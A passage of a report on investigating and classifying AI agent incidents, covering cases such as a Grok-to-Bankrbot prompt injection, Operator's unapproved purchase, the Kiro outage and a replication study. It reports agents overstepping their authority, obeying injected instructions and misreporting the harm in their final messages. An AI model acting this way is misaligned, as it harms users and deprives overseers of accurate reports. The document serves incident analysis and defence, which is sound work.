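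An incident record should therefore give the nominal and realised values with their dates, and explain how the classifier calculated the net loss. The choice of figure can also determine whether an incident meets a legal reporting threshold set in euros or dollars.

### Grok and Bankrbot

In May 2026 an attacker used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to pass a payment instruction to Bankrbot, an AI agent that carries out cryptocurrency transactions in response to posts. Grok answers questions publicly on X. Bankrbot's operator, Bankr, automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and Grok's account had one.

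The attack was a prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in material that a model will read. The attacker first gave Grok's wallet a membership token that reportedly let it do more on Bankr. A public post then led Grok to decode a disguised message, and Grok's reply contained a payment instruction addressed to Bankrbot. Bankrbot treated the instruction as a valid order and sent 3 billion DRB tokens to the attacker.

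Calling the event "Grok's" error would direct attention to the wrong system, because Grok only wrote a reply and Bankrbot moved the money. An earlier version of Bankr's agent had ignored Grok's replies to prevent this kind of attack, but its developers left the block out when they rewrote the software. Bankr has since added a stricter block. It also points users to controls such as restricted access keys and a setting that stops posts on X from triggering transactions.

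Reports of the tokens' nominal value vary. CryptoSlate gives $155,000 to $200,000, BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* gives nearly $174,000, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* gives about $200,000. They agree on the number of tokens, so that number is a firmer basis for a record than any of the dollar values.

Bankr's developer said that 80% of the funds had been returned. The DRB Task Force, which represents holders of the token, said the attacker offered to return funds only after the community had obtained his personal details. The group insisted that the event was theft, while CryptoSlate cites reports that the attacker kept some of the tokens as an informal reward for finding the flaw. At the prices reported for the transfer, the missing 20% would be worth $31,000 to $40,000. This is a rough estimate of the net loss, because the attacker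 quickly sold the tokens and the returned funds may not have had the same value.

It is also unclear who suffered the loss. Bankr says it holds no keys and that whoever controls Grok's X account controls the wallet. Yet BeInCrypto reports that the returned money went to Bankr, and the DRB community was discussing what to do about the rest. Anyone classifying the incident needs to establish who owned the tokens before assigning a net loss.

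### AIXBT

AIXBT is an automated commentator on cryptocurrency markets. On March 18, 2025, an attacker took about 55 ETH (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain), worth about $100,000, from a wallet that AIXBT used to build model portfolios.

Reports disagree about AIXBT's role in the loss of $100,000 worth of ETH. The agent's maintainer, who uses the name 0rxbt, called the event a "dashboard access hack" and said it was "not a result of agent manipulation", according to The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025). The same article suggests that the attacker coaxed the agent into paying through a series of social media posts. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003*, the attacker entered the dashboard at 2:00 a.m. UTC and queued two fraudulent prompts telling the agent to make the transfer.

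The dashboard explanation fits most of these details. Someone who controlled the dashboard could use a channel meant for the agent's operators to order the theft, without having to fool the agent in public. On this account, AIXBT did carry out the theft, but the decisive failure was the break-in. Better protection of the dashboard would have helped, but training the model to distrust strangers' posts would not have.

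That makes AIXBT a weaker example of a tricked agent than Bankrbot, which accepted an instruction from a public post. The AIXBT incident is close to an ordinary account theft in which the agent was used to make the payment. The maintainer had a reason to prefer this explanation, since AIXBT has its own traded token and a flaw in the agent could put off investors. No detailed technical analysis had appeared when The Block published its article. A careful record would list unauthorised access as the reported cause and leave the agent's role uncertain.

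The OECD's *AI Crypto Bot AIXBT Hacked* (2025) describes the event as "a malfunction or misuse of the AI system" without specifying which. A malfunction is a problem with the agent, while misuse could describe a thief operating a system that worked as designed. AIXBT's team paused the dashboard, moved to new servers and replaced its keys, which suggests that they treated the event as a break-in.

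### Purchases nobody approved

The best-documented unauthorised purchase also involved the smallest loss. In 2025 the technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses its own web browser, to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. He logged it in to grocery services where he had saved his credit cards, which let it make purchases although he had asked only for a search.

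Operator found eggs for $5.99 on one site, but the site had a $20 minimum order. The agent switched to Instacart, a delivery service, and bought a dozen there for $13.19. A tip and four fees raised the total to $31.43. Fowler recounts in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025) that he learned of the purchase from his credit card app. The agent then reported the price as $19.68.

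OpenAI had designed Operator to ask for confirmation before a purchase. The company acknowledged that the agent had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards, and said it was making the confirmation rules stricter. Fowler does not mention a refund. The eggs arrived, so his net loss was the charge minus what they were worth to him. The AI Incident Database lists the case as *Incident 1028*. Although the sum was small, the record is useful because the same failure could occur with a far more expensive item.

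Confirmation can work when the software enforces it. In tests by Wang and colleagues, none of the five models caused harm when a simulated user had to approve the relevant actions. But GPT-5.6-luna completed only 7 of 27 tasks under this rule, compared with 94 of 234 without any defence. A company that finds confirmations slow may be tempted to loosen them. In control sessions, where the researchers had removed the hazard blamed for the original incident, agents rarely caused harm, and most of the exceptions came from two shopping tests. Agents may go wrong with purchases even without an unusual hazard.

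Investigating such a purchase requires evidence of what the user approved. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a report on a banking conference, notes that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. The written request showed what Fowler had approved, while the card payment alone would have looked like any other grocery order.

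Fortune (2026) describes a design that would supply the missing evidence. The agent's provider would keep a digitally signed record of the rule the user had approved, linked to a reference number for the task. The shop would check the proposed purchase against that rule before taking payment. A ban on buying would then stop the order even if the agent was logged in to an account with a saved card. The shop would also record its decision, which would help an investigator distinguish an agent that broke its instructions from a customer who regretted an order.

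### Runaway cloud bills

Cloud companies charge for computing power by use, so an agent can spend money without making a payment. In May 2026 an agent spent money this way while scanning DN42, a network that hobbyists use to practise internet routing. Its operator had given it a deadline and full access to an AWS account.

The agent chose five large servers, each with 48 virtual processors, along with other services to distribute the work. It then ran its set-up template repeatedly, and each run created another copy of the system. The operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. Members of the DN42 community estimated that a $5-a-month server could have handled the job.

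AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894, a cut of 71%. The operator's net loss was that amount minus the few dollars a sensible scan would have cost. These figures come from InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), which relies on an account by the network engineer Lan Tian. They are precise, but an investigator would still want to check them against the AWS invoice.

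Delayed billing data made the loss worse. AWS's cost data can be up to 24 hours old, and its budget alerts use the same data, so an alert may arrive after an agent has spent the money. AWS records new servers within minutes, so InfoQ recommends alerts on these as well as on costs. It also recommends account rules that prevent an agent from starting expensive servers. The operator reportedly concluded that "next time a better agent is needed". A better agent might have chosen a smaller server, but it would still have had unlimited authority to spend.

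InfoQ compares this case with a $14,000 bill that a three-person agency received for one day's use of AWS. Attackers had stolen the agency's access keys and used them to run Claude models through Bedrock, AWS's service for renting AI models. The agency had been experimenting with a chatbot, but the chatbot did not initiate the spending. This was a theft of AI services, so it belongs in a different category from the DN42 bill, even though both victims learned of the problem from a charge.

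The Next Web's *Amazon spent $1.8m on a Claude job that failed* attributes the overspending to an expensive default model and missing cost controls. Amazon replied that it was still learning how to use the technology and that a few isolated examples did not represent its teams' work. People normally choose the model and the controls, so the $1.8 million is the cost of a failed AI project rather than a loss from an agent incident, unless an agent decided to start or continue the spending.

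### Bad trades and lost revenue

None of the losses above came from a bad trade. Lobstar Wilde was a trading agent, but it lost the tokens by giving them away. The $50.4 million swap that Talos describes was a disastrous trade, but Talos attributes it to a user and mentions no agent. To classify a trading loss as an agent incident, an investigator would need to show that the agent chose the order and that the order was faulty when the agent placed it. A reasonable trade can still lose money when prices fall, and conventional trading software can also cause huge losses, as it did at Knight Capital in 2012.

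Revenue lost to an outage is hard to measure even when the outage is well documented. PocketOS's outage disrupted car-rental offices, but some customers who arrived that Saturday may have collected their cars later, so the rental firms may have recovered some of the income. Estimating the loss would require the firms' booking records from before and after the outage, with delayed rentals separated from cancelled ones.

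The length of the disputed AWS outage of December 2025 is poor evidence of a large revenue loss. Docker, a software company, describes a 13-hour outage and rejects Amazon's denial that AI was responsible. Amazon says the outage affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for viewing cloud spending, in one of 39 geographic regions, and that it received no customer inquiries about it. Even if Docker is right about the cause, the failure of a cost-viewing tool would not have stopped customers' servers from running or AWS from charging for them.

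### Effects on whole markets

Agents have affected the prices of individual tokens. AIXBT's token fell by more than 21% on the day of the theft, according to The Block, and the OECD entry lists the fall as "market disruption". LOBSTAR rose after the mistaken transfer. Within 24 hours, its total value reached about $13 million and traders had exchanged about $42 million worth. Each change was a reaction to news about one agent in a small market where prices move easily, and neither amounts to a market-wide disturbance.

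The market-wide cryptocurrency crash of October 10, 2025, destroyed about $19.3 billion in value, some of which later returned, and forced the closure of at least 1.6 million accounts that had traded with borrowed money. SKrypto's *Gone in 60 Seconds* describes the cause as disputed and lists possible causes including a deliberate attack, a systemic failure, too much borrowing and weak regulation of the firms that quote prices. None of these explanations requires a language-model agent. Attributing such a crash to agents would require trading records that show which orders came from them, and evidence that those orders started or deepened the fall. Evidence of automated trading would not be enough, because conventional programs also trade without human approval.

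## Telling an agent failure from a software bug or a human error

Someone has to check that an agent was involved before classifying the cause. When Wang and colleagues checked their incident records, they found sources that contradicted a story about a deleted Swedish television season.

In October 2026 the newspaper Aftonbladet reported, citing unnamed sources, that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to a server and that the agent had deleted a finished season of *The Challenge Sverige*. On October 14 the news service Omni repeated the story under a headline that presented the agent's role as fact. The article itself, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026), attributed the claim to Aftonbladet's sources. The broadcaster, TV4, had confirmed only a "technical breakdown" and knew nothing about an AI agent.

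By the end of that day, TV4's programme director had blamed the "human factor" and denied that an AI agent had acted independently. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, pointed out that the director's statement did not rule out AI involvement. This doubt was reasonable because a person could have approved a deletion an agent had proposed. Five days later, Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reported that TV4's investigation had found human error and no AI involvement.

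TV4 investigated its own programme, and Priestley cites no logs, so the finding is not conclusive, but it is better evidence than anonymous sources. The harm was real whatever the cause. The backup had also failed, so editors had to recut the season from raw footage, and the premiere moved to 2027. A database should not count this event as an agent incident, but a record marked "contradicted" would help readers who see the original headline.

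Wang and colleagues look for the most detailed source behind each story. They rank a company's own post-mortem (its account of what went wrong) highest, followed by a vendor's confirmation, a security advisory, a researcher's disclosure, a victim's account and, last, news reports alone. Of the 199 incidents they judged suitable for replication, 29 had only news reports as sources. The ranking is based on detail rather than neutrality, and the company that knows most about an incident often has the most to lose from explaining it.

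### How an agent failure differs

In an agent failure, the harm follows from an action the model chose. Wang and colleagues apply this test when selecting incidents to replicate. They exclude cases where the vendor's own infrastructure failed or where the agent did what a malicious owner wanted.

A conventional program given the same inputs in the same state normally does the same thing each time, but a model's choice can vary between runs. In one rebuilt incident, an agent built on GPT-5.6-luna edited a wiki without approval in 12 of 30 repeated sessions. A single harmless rerun therefore does not rule out an agent failure. Harm that recurs in every run can also be an agent failure. In another rebuilt incident, the same model ran a clean-up script that reached the user's home directory in all 30 sessions.

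Agents also tend to cause damage with valid credentials. At PocketOS, Railway's system accepted a valid token and carried out the deletion as designed. Valid credentials help distinguish an agent failure from a break-in, but not from a human error, because an employee would use the same access. In the attack on Hugging Face, however, OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials.

An agent failure may have no defective line of code to patch. The delay that Railway added after the PocketOS deletion, for example, did not change the model. Some incidents combine an ordinary bug with an agent failure. A software crash erased Lobstar Wilde's record of its tokens, and the agent then decided how many to send.

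Finally, an agent may misreport what it did. In the rebuilt incidents, the agent's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash and in 18 of 49 with GPT-5.6-luna. Investigators should therefore determine the damage by checking the files, accounts or databases themselves.

| | Ordinary software bug | Human error | Agent failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| What selected the harmful action | Code written in advance | A person | A model, during the task |
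| Result if the situation recurs | Usually the same | May differ | May differ |
| Most useful evidence | The code, its version and its settings | The person's commands and what they knew | The agent's tool calls and what it had read before them |
| Usual repair | Correct the code | Add review or limit access | Limit access or require approval outside the model |

An event can fall into more than one category. At DataTalks.Club, the agent proposed the command that deleted the course platform and Alexey Grigorev let it run, so a record that names only one of them is incomplete.

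### Knight Capital as an ordinary software failure

The US trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on August 1, 2012, through automated software that used no AI model. The SEC, the US securities regulator, describes the events in its 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

Knight's order router split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent those to the market. The router still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted completed trades and signaled Power Peg to stop, but did not retest the function. In July 2012 the firm installed new code that reused the switch that had activated Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

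When trading began, the seven updated servers handled their orders correctly. On the eighth, the switch activated Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it could no longer detect when a parent order was complete. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

The seven working servers made the fault easy to isolate, because similar orders produced correct trades under the new code and runaway trades under the old code, and anyone could inspect the difference. Comparing two copies of an agent doesn't isolate a fault as cleanly, because even identical copies may make different choices.

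People also contributed to the loss, so calling the incident a software bug doesn't explain why the firm failed to stop the trades. Knight had no second technician review the installation, and before the market opened, its staff did not act on 97 automated emails that pointed to the error. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked it to any control that would stop trading. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty for violations that included these missing safeguards.

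An enforcement order also has a narrower purpose than an engineering investigation. Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), an engineer's blog post, argues that the SEC's order cannot serve as a post-mortem, which has to explain how an event happened. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. The order is a good source for the sequence of events, but its list of missing controls reflects the rule the SEC was enforcing.

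If a coding agent had installed the new code and skipped the eighth server, the omission would have been an agent failure, but a conventional bug would still have caused the runaway trades. Classifying each step separately avoids forcing such an event into one category.

### Testing a reported cause

Wang and colleagues test reported causes by experiment, using a method called ROGUE-AI. They treat each incident report as a claim that an agent causes a certain harm more often when a particular hazard is present. The hazard is the part of the agent's environment identified in the report as the cause, such as a test copy of a website that shares its database with the live site. AI agents do most of the work of finding reports and building the tests, but conventional code checks whether harm occurred.

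The replication of the Replit deletion shows the steps:

1. **Write down the claim.** It has five parts: the task, the environment, the hazard, the harmful action and the harm. Here the task is to fix a bug during a code freeze. The hazard is a set of software tests that uses the production database, the harmful action is running those tests, and the harm is the loss of production records.

2. **Rebuild the incident offline.** The builder uses invented data and only those facts that the report and its primary sources state. Neutral defaults fill the gaps. The builder may not add a rule, pressure or a hint, because any of these could change the model's decision.

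3. **Build a matched control.** This is a second copy that lacks only the hazard. In the Replit control, the tests use a temporary database, so the agent has the same bug to fix and the same reason to run them.

4. **Check both copies.** A scripted reckless agent must cause the harm in the first copy and must be unable to cause it in the control. A model from another vendor checks that ordinary work on the task would lead to the hazard.

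5. **Run the models.** Each model attempts the task at least three times in each copy. After every session, code inspects what remains of the files, database or account balances and ignores the agent's own account.

6. **Compare the harm rates.** The difference between the two copies estimates the effect of the hazard, which Wang and colleagues write as τ (tau):

τ = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)]

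The first term is the probability of harm, h, when the experimenter puts the hazard, H, in place. The second is the probability of harm when the experimenter removes it. The "do" marks a deliberate change, as opposed to an observation. Changing only the hazard isolates one cause, while comparing companies whose agents have deleted data with companies whose agents have not would not, because the two groups may differ in many ways.

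Across all the replications, GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in 64 of 357 sessions with the hazard (18%) and in 1 of 549 control sessions (0.2%). The average estimate of τ for that model is therefore about 18 percentage points.

A positive τ supports the reported cause for the model tested, but it does not divide the blame between the agent and the people who set it up. Both copies use the same agent. To find out whether a person would have made the same mistake, a researcher would have to give people the same task and access, which ROGUE-AI does not do.

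### What the replications found

Wang and colleagues built 108 replications of 96 incidents and tested five recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on them. The models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard, compared with at most 1% of control sessions. A gap this large is good evidence that the hazards, rather than the tasks alone, caused most of the harm.

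The study's headline figure, that ROGUE-AI reproduced the harm in 89% of replications, needs careful interpretation. In the main runs, at least one of the five models caused the harm in 57 of the 108 replications (53%). Only 32 of those 57 passed a statistical test against their controls. Another 23 produced harm too rarely to pass, and 2 had no usable control.

The researchers then went back to the 51 replications in which no model had caused harm. Older or weaker models caused the reported harm in 23 of them without any changes to the setup. Another 16 produced it after changes such as giving the agent more turns or restoring a product detail that the original report had left out. This brought the total to 96 of 108, or 89%. That figure means that some model could produce the reported harm in a plausible reconstruction. It does not mean that recent models would repeat 89% of the incidents,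 or that 89% of the reports named the right cause.

Most of the incidents that caused real-world harm had no attacker, and the agent was usually doing its assigned task when it missed an ordinary hazard. Human error can still be involved, since a person may have created the hazard or asked for the harmful step.

To separate these possibilities, Wang and colleagues returned to the first harmful step in 208 sessions and had the same model choose again after one change to what it saw. Removing the task's request for that step, or the pressure to take it, at least halved the harm in 63 sessions. In 53 sessions, including some of those 63, a warning at either of two points also at least halved the harm, which suggests the agent had not seen the hazard. The task, missing information or both contributed to the harm in 94 sessions. The case for blaming the model's decision is strongest in the 22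 of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 49 sessions where it repeated the harm even with a warning immediately before the step.

Differences between the rebuilt incidents explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, while differences between the five models explained only 2%. An investigator should therefore examine the task and the agent's access before concluding that a better model would have prevented the harm. The model still matters in some cases. Across the five models, agents wiped the production records in about half of the Replit sessions, but GPT-5.6-luna did so in none of 60 repeated sessions.

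Some incidents are too complex to reproduce in full. For the attack on Hugging Face, the researchers tested only how the agents had begun to coordinate. They gave 70 agents separate workspaces and left half of them without a key they needed. When a configuration file listed a shared message board, 11 of the 35 agents without a key posted requests for help. When the file listed a read-only site instead, none of the 70 agents posted, although the board was still running. This is evidence that the shared board was a cause of the coordination, but it does not explain the break-in that followed.

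### Limits of rebuilding without company logs

Public reports seldom include the model's version, its full instructions, the earlier conversation or the last output the agent read before the harmful action. Anyone building a replication has to guess these details or use defaults. In the Replit replication, the agent destroys records by running tests, whereas SaaStr described an agent that issued destructive commands after its database queries returned nothing. The replication is evidence that the shared database is a hazard, but it does not show that the original agent took the same steps.

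Two builders can also reconstruct the same incident differently. When another model independently rebuilt 11 of the incidents, the overall harm rates were similar, but only 6 of the 11 pairs matched on whether the incident repeated. Seven of the 108 replications had no control that differed only in the hazard, so something other than the hazard may have caused part of their measured effect.

A failed replication does not show that the report was false. If a model causes no harm in 15 sessions, its true harm rate in that reconstruction could still be as high as about 20%. Twelve replications never reproduced the harm. Seven of them involved destructive commands or cloud systems, and their reports included the harmful command but little about what led to it.

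A company investigating its own incident can run a stronger test because it can restore the original model, instructions and conversation, then change one condition at a time. It should save all three before anyone updates the agent or clears its history.

### The Kiro outage

The dispute over Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, is over what counts as the cause when an agent has more access than its operator intended. In December 2025, Cost Explorer, AWS's tool for viewing costs, failed in one region of mainland China. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had used Kiro to make changes and that the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the sources blamed this decision for a 13-hour outage.

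Amazon told the Financial Times that the problem was "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". It said Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the employee involved had broader permissions than expected. In its public statement, Amazon attributed the outage to a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem.

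Amazon and press reports agree that AI tools were involved and that there was an access problem. Amazon acknowledged the tools' role when it called their involvement a "coincidence". The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (2026) explains that Kiro normally needs approval from two people, but that it had its operator's permissions, which a human error had made too broad. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* goes further and says Kiro bypassed the two-person approval. The Verge's account does not show that the agent defeated a working control, because the permissions may have let it proceed without approval.

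#### What each side gets right

Amazon is right that narrower permissions could have prevented the outage, whether a person or an agent issued the command. The company later required peer review for production access, a safeguard that would also catch a person's mistake.

But the access problem does not rule out an agent failure. Broad permissions made the deletion possible, and someone or something still had to choose it. An engineer with the same permissions could have made the same mistake, but that does not show that an engineer did. In its public statement, Amazon neither denies the reported decision to delete the environment nor gives a different account of who or what made it.

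The press account's main strength is that it addresses this missing step, but it relies on unnamed sources, and Amazon has not published its internal report on the cause. One source said that engineers had let the agent resolve the issue "without intervention", according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. Blaming only the agent would leave out the human decision not to supervise it.

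ROGUE-AI provides only weak evidence for either side of the dispute. In its replication based on the Kiro reports, GPT-5.6-luna caused no harm in 30 repeated sessions. But Kiro may have used a different model, and the replication lacked the conversation and tool outputs that preceded the reported deletion.

#### Recording a disputed cause

A classifier can record both accounts without treating them as equally well supported on every point. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* puts the reported deletion and Amazon's objection in one description. Separate fields would let readers see where the accounts conflict.

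| Field | Entry | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's involvement | Engineers were using Kiro | Press sources; Amazon accepts that AI tools were involved |
| Harmful action | Kiro deleted the environment | Press sources; Amazon's public statement does not address it |
| Access | Permissions were broader than intended | Both accounts |
| Human supervision | Engineers reportedly let Kiro work without intervention | One unnamed press source |
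| Duration | About 13 hours | Press sources; Amazon calls the interruption "brief" |
| Cause | Excessive access, with a reported agent decision | Access agreed; the agent's role disputed |

The Financial Times's sources also described a second outage involving Amazon's AI tools, which Amazon says did not affect AWS. This second reported outage needs its own record because evidence about the December outage cannot confirm it.

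The Kiro outage belongs among agent incidents for now, with its cause marked as disputed. The television deletion should be excluded because TV4's investigation found no AI involvement. If Amazon's session logs showed that an engineer had independently entered the deletion command, the Kiro outage would be reclassified as a human error. If Kiro had chosen and issued the command according to the logs, the record should list both the agent's decision and the excessive access as causes.

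## Recording the cause

An agent incident can have several root causes. The deletion at DataTalks.Club would not have happened if Alexey Grigorev had copied the Terraform state file to his new computer. It would also not have happened if the agent had left the current state file in place, or if Grigorev had checked what the "destroy" command would delete.

Published accounts of this deletion name different causes. Fortune (2026) names a small set-up mistake on a new laptop as the root cause, while Tom's Hardware blames improper supervision. Wang and colleagues record that the agent acted on the wrong target. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview with Grigorev, describes "a chain of small, reasonable-sounding decisions". All four fit the facts, and a classification scheme gives a rule for choosing among them, but the available schemes serve different purposes and so use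 different rules.

### System, contextual and cognitive factors

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose a scheme for investigators who can obtain a company's internal records. It has three groups of causes:

- **System factors** are the parts of an agent that stay the same from one use to the next. They include its training data, the methods used to train it, its scaffolding and its system prompt, which is the developer's standing instructions.
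- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular use: how the user defined the task, which tools the agent had, and what information reached it.
- **Cognitive errors** are visible flaws in how the agent handled the task. It may overlook an input, misunderstand it, choose a bad course of action or carry out a good one badly. The term does not imply a human-like mind.

This scheme borrows from aviation accident investigation, which traces a pilot's error back to working conditions, supervision and company practice. The scheme likewise traces an agent's cognitive error back to the system and contextual factors that explain why it occurred. An investigator who stops at "the agent misunderstood the task" has not yet found anything the developer or user can change.

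System and contextual factors can be hard to tell apart, and Ezell and colleagues advise choosing whichever group helps identify a useful fix. That works for a single investigation, but it is a poor basis for statistics because two investigators could file the same fact in different groups.

Each group needs different evidence:

| Evidence | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| System prompt, scaffolding logs, system documentation, record of recent changes | System factors |
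| User's prompts, web pages and other outside material the agent read | Contextual factors |
| Tool versions, permissions, errors, and the tool's state before and after | Contextual factors |
| Model's written reasoning, its outputs and actions, timestamps | All three groups |

Only the information in the last row helps to identify a cognitive error, and news reports seldom contain any of it. Ezell and colleagues illustrate the problem with EchoLeak, the crafted-email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Public information shows that the email contained hidden instructions and that Copilot's filters missed them, but not whether the model mistook the instructions for a legitimate request or recognised them as suspicious and complied anyway.

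Session logs can show whether an agent had evidence of a hazard before it caused harm. Wang and colleagues used a model to review 164 sessions in which agents caused harm in reconstructed incidents. In 64 of them, the agent had already read a tool output that showed the hazard, so a cognitive error is a reasonable label. In 15 of those, the agent quoted the evidence without treating it as a risk, which points to a failure of understanding. In the other 100 sessions, no tool output had shown the hazard before the harm, so missing information, a contextual factor, is the better starting point.

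An agent's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its action, so an investigator should compare it with the recorded tool calls. The vendor may also delete the logs or never store them. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, and that some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the vendors stored nothing. As soon as a company discovers an incident, it should ask the vendor to preserve any logs.

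### One main cause per incident

Anyone counting causes across many incidents needs a simpler scheme. For ROGUE-AI, Wang and colleagues gave each incident one root cause. When a report named several causes, they chose the one closest to the agent's decision. The table shows their labels for the 199 incidents they judged suitable for replication.

| Root cause | Why the agent's action caused harm | Incidents |
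|---|---|---|
| Untrusted instruction | It followed text from a web page, email or other untrusted source | 82 |
| Unchecked authority | It took a major step without the approval or limit a human process would require | 27 |
| Goal overreach | It left its assigned scope, tampered with tests or escaped a sandbox | 27 |
| Wrong target | It acted on the wrong database, path, recipient, account or amount | 25 |
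| Untrusted component | It used a tool or package that was malicious or had changed after approval | 21 |
| Instruction disregard | It broke an explicit rule from its user or owner | 8 |
| Fabrication | It stated something false and somebody relied on it | 6 |
| Failure escalation | Its attempt to recover from an error caused the harm | 2 |
| Manipulation | A person or another agent persuaded or pressured it | 1 |

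Untrusted instructions account for 41% of the incidents, but mostly because researchers often demonstrate them. They were the cause in 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on commercial products, but in only 2 of the 72 incidents that did real-world harm. Among those 72, the most common causes were wrong target (23) and unchecked authority (21). A company deciding what to guard against should give more weight to the incidents that did real-world harm.

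Excessive authority probably contributed to many more incidents than the 27 labeled "unchecked authority", because labelers could use that label only when no other cause fit. For example, the DataTalks.Club incident counts as "wrong target", although the agent also had permission to delete the live platform.

*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) sorts causes by which of four layers of control failed: the controls on a single agent, the interaction between agents, human oversight, or operations such as deployment, monitoring and rollback. The primary cause is the earliest layer that would have stopped the failure if it had worked, and coders list other layers as secondary causes.

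This rule put 52 of the 62 incidents in the first layer. Telukunta and colleagues acknowledge that the rule favors that layer, because better limits on a single agent could also have stopped many failures of oversight. But in their secondary codes, human oversight played a part in 69% of incidents and operations in 79%. Someone who read only the primary codes might spend the whole safety budget on the agent and nothing on approvals or recovery.

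### The OWASP list

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, released one for agents in December 2025. Giskard (2025), an AI testing company, gives the ten categories in order:

1. Agent Goal Hijack
2. Tool Misuse and Exploitation
3. Identity and Privilege Abuse
4. Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities
5. Unexpected Code Execution
6. Memory and Context Poisoning
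7. Insecure Inter-Agent Communication
8. Cascading Failures
9. Human-Agent Trust Exploitation
10. Rogue Agents

The OWASP list helps a security team check its defences and describe weaknesses in terms other teams recognise. It is less suited to naming a single cause. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, tool misuse can result from ambiguous prompts, excessive privileges or poisoned inputs. Each of these causes needs a different fix.

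The categories also overlap. OWASP (2025) gives the Amazon Q case as an example of tool misuse, but "supply chain" fits at least as well because an attacker had inserted the destructive instructions into the product's code before its release. The closest match under ROGUE-AI's definitions would be "untrusted component". A record that uses an OWASP category should also state the specific weakness.

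### What the user could see, stop or undo

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* classifies failures by what went wrong between the agent and the people who used or encountered it. Its 12 failure modes come from 695 incidents, and one incident can have several modes.

| Stage | Failure modes, with number of incidents |
|---|---|
| While the agent is working | Boundary violation (261), unclear provenance (224), unclear agent role (88), insufficient control (81), limited visibility (38) |
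| After something goes wrong | Failure goes undetected (152), no timely intervention (60), intervention or handoff failure (42), no effective repair (42) |
| Over repeated use | Accumulated behavioural drift (56), unhealthy dependency (54), overextension of delegated authority (44) |

These modes help with redesigning a product because they identify the control the user lacked. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* lists the Replit deletion under insufficient control, since the user's freeze had no effect. PocketOS appears under no timely intervention, because nobody could have reacted within nine seconds. Kiro appears under overextension of delegated authority, a label based on the disputed press account of what the agent did. A designer could not tell from ROGUE-AI's labels whether the user needed a working freeze, a delay or a narrower permission.

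The totals are a poor guide to incidents that cost money or damage systems, because in 453 of the 695 cases the user took part at every step. Many of those cases involved false information from a chatbot or an unhealthy relationship with one. The more autonomous cases are more like the incidents this report covers, and they account for 54 of the 60 cases in which people had no time to intervene.

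### The agent's attempt and the environment's response

An agent that tries to delete a live database causes no loss if its permissions block the command. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, separates these two parts of an out-of-scope event:

e = a × b

Here a is the probability that the agent attempts something outside its approved scope at a given step, and b is the probability that such an attempt succeeds. Their product, e, is the probability of an out-of-scope effect at that step.

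Suppose one agent attempts a forbidden deletion on 5% of steps and nothing blocks it. Then e = 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. A second agent attempts one on 50% of steps, but its permissions block nine attempts in ten, so e = 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Both agents delete data equally often, but the first mainly needs tighter permissions, while the second has a serious behavioural problem. Without its restrictions, the second agent would delete data ten times as often if its behaviour stayed the same. Even at 5% per step, the chance of at least one deletion in ten steps is about 40% if nothing else ends the run.

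Experiments can measure both how often agents attempt prohibited actions and how often those attempts succeed. Bouke cites a 2026 study by Yu, Carroll and Bentley in which one model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41%, so about half of the runs with an attempt succeeded. In another evaluation he cites, agents made an attempt in 23 of 25 runs but succeeded in only 3. The attempt rates are similar, and most of the difference in outcomes comes from what the environment allowed.

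Bouke cautions that the formula does not cleanly divide responsibility between agent and environment, because an agent may try more often after being blocked, or choose what to attempt based on which tools it can see.

In 20 of the 22 incidents in Bouke's audit, the environment allowed an out-of-scope effect. The other two were experiments designed to keep any effect inside a sandbox. This is good evidence that weak boundaries contributed to the reported incidents, but it does not mean that b is 20/22, because people usually report an incident after an attempt succeeds, so the record leaves out most blocked attempts. Only one of the 22 happened in ordinary use, and most of the rest came from developers' tests and evaluations.

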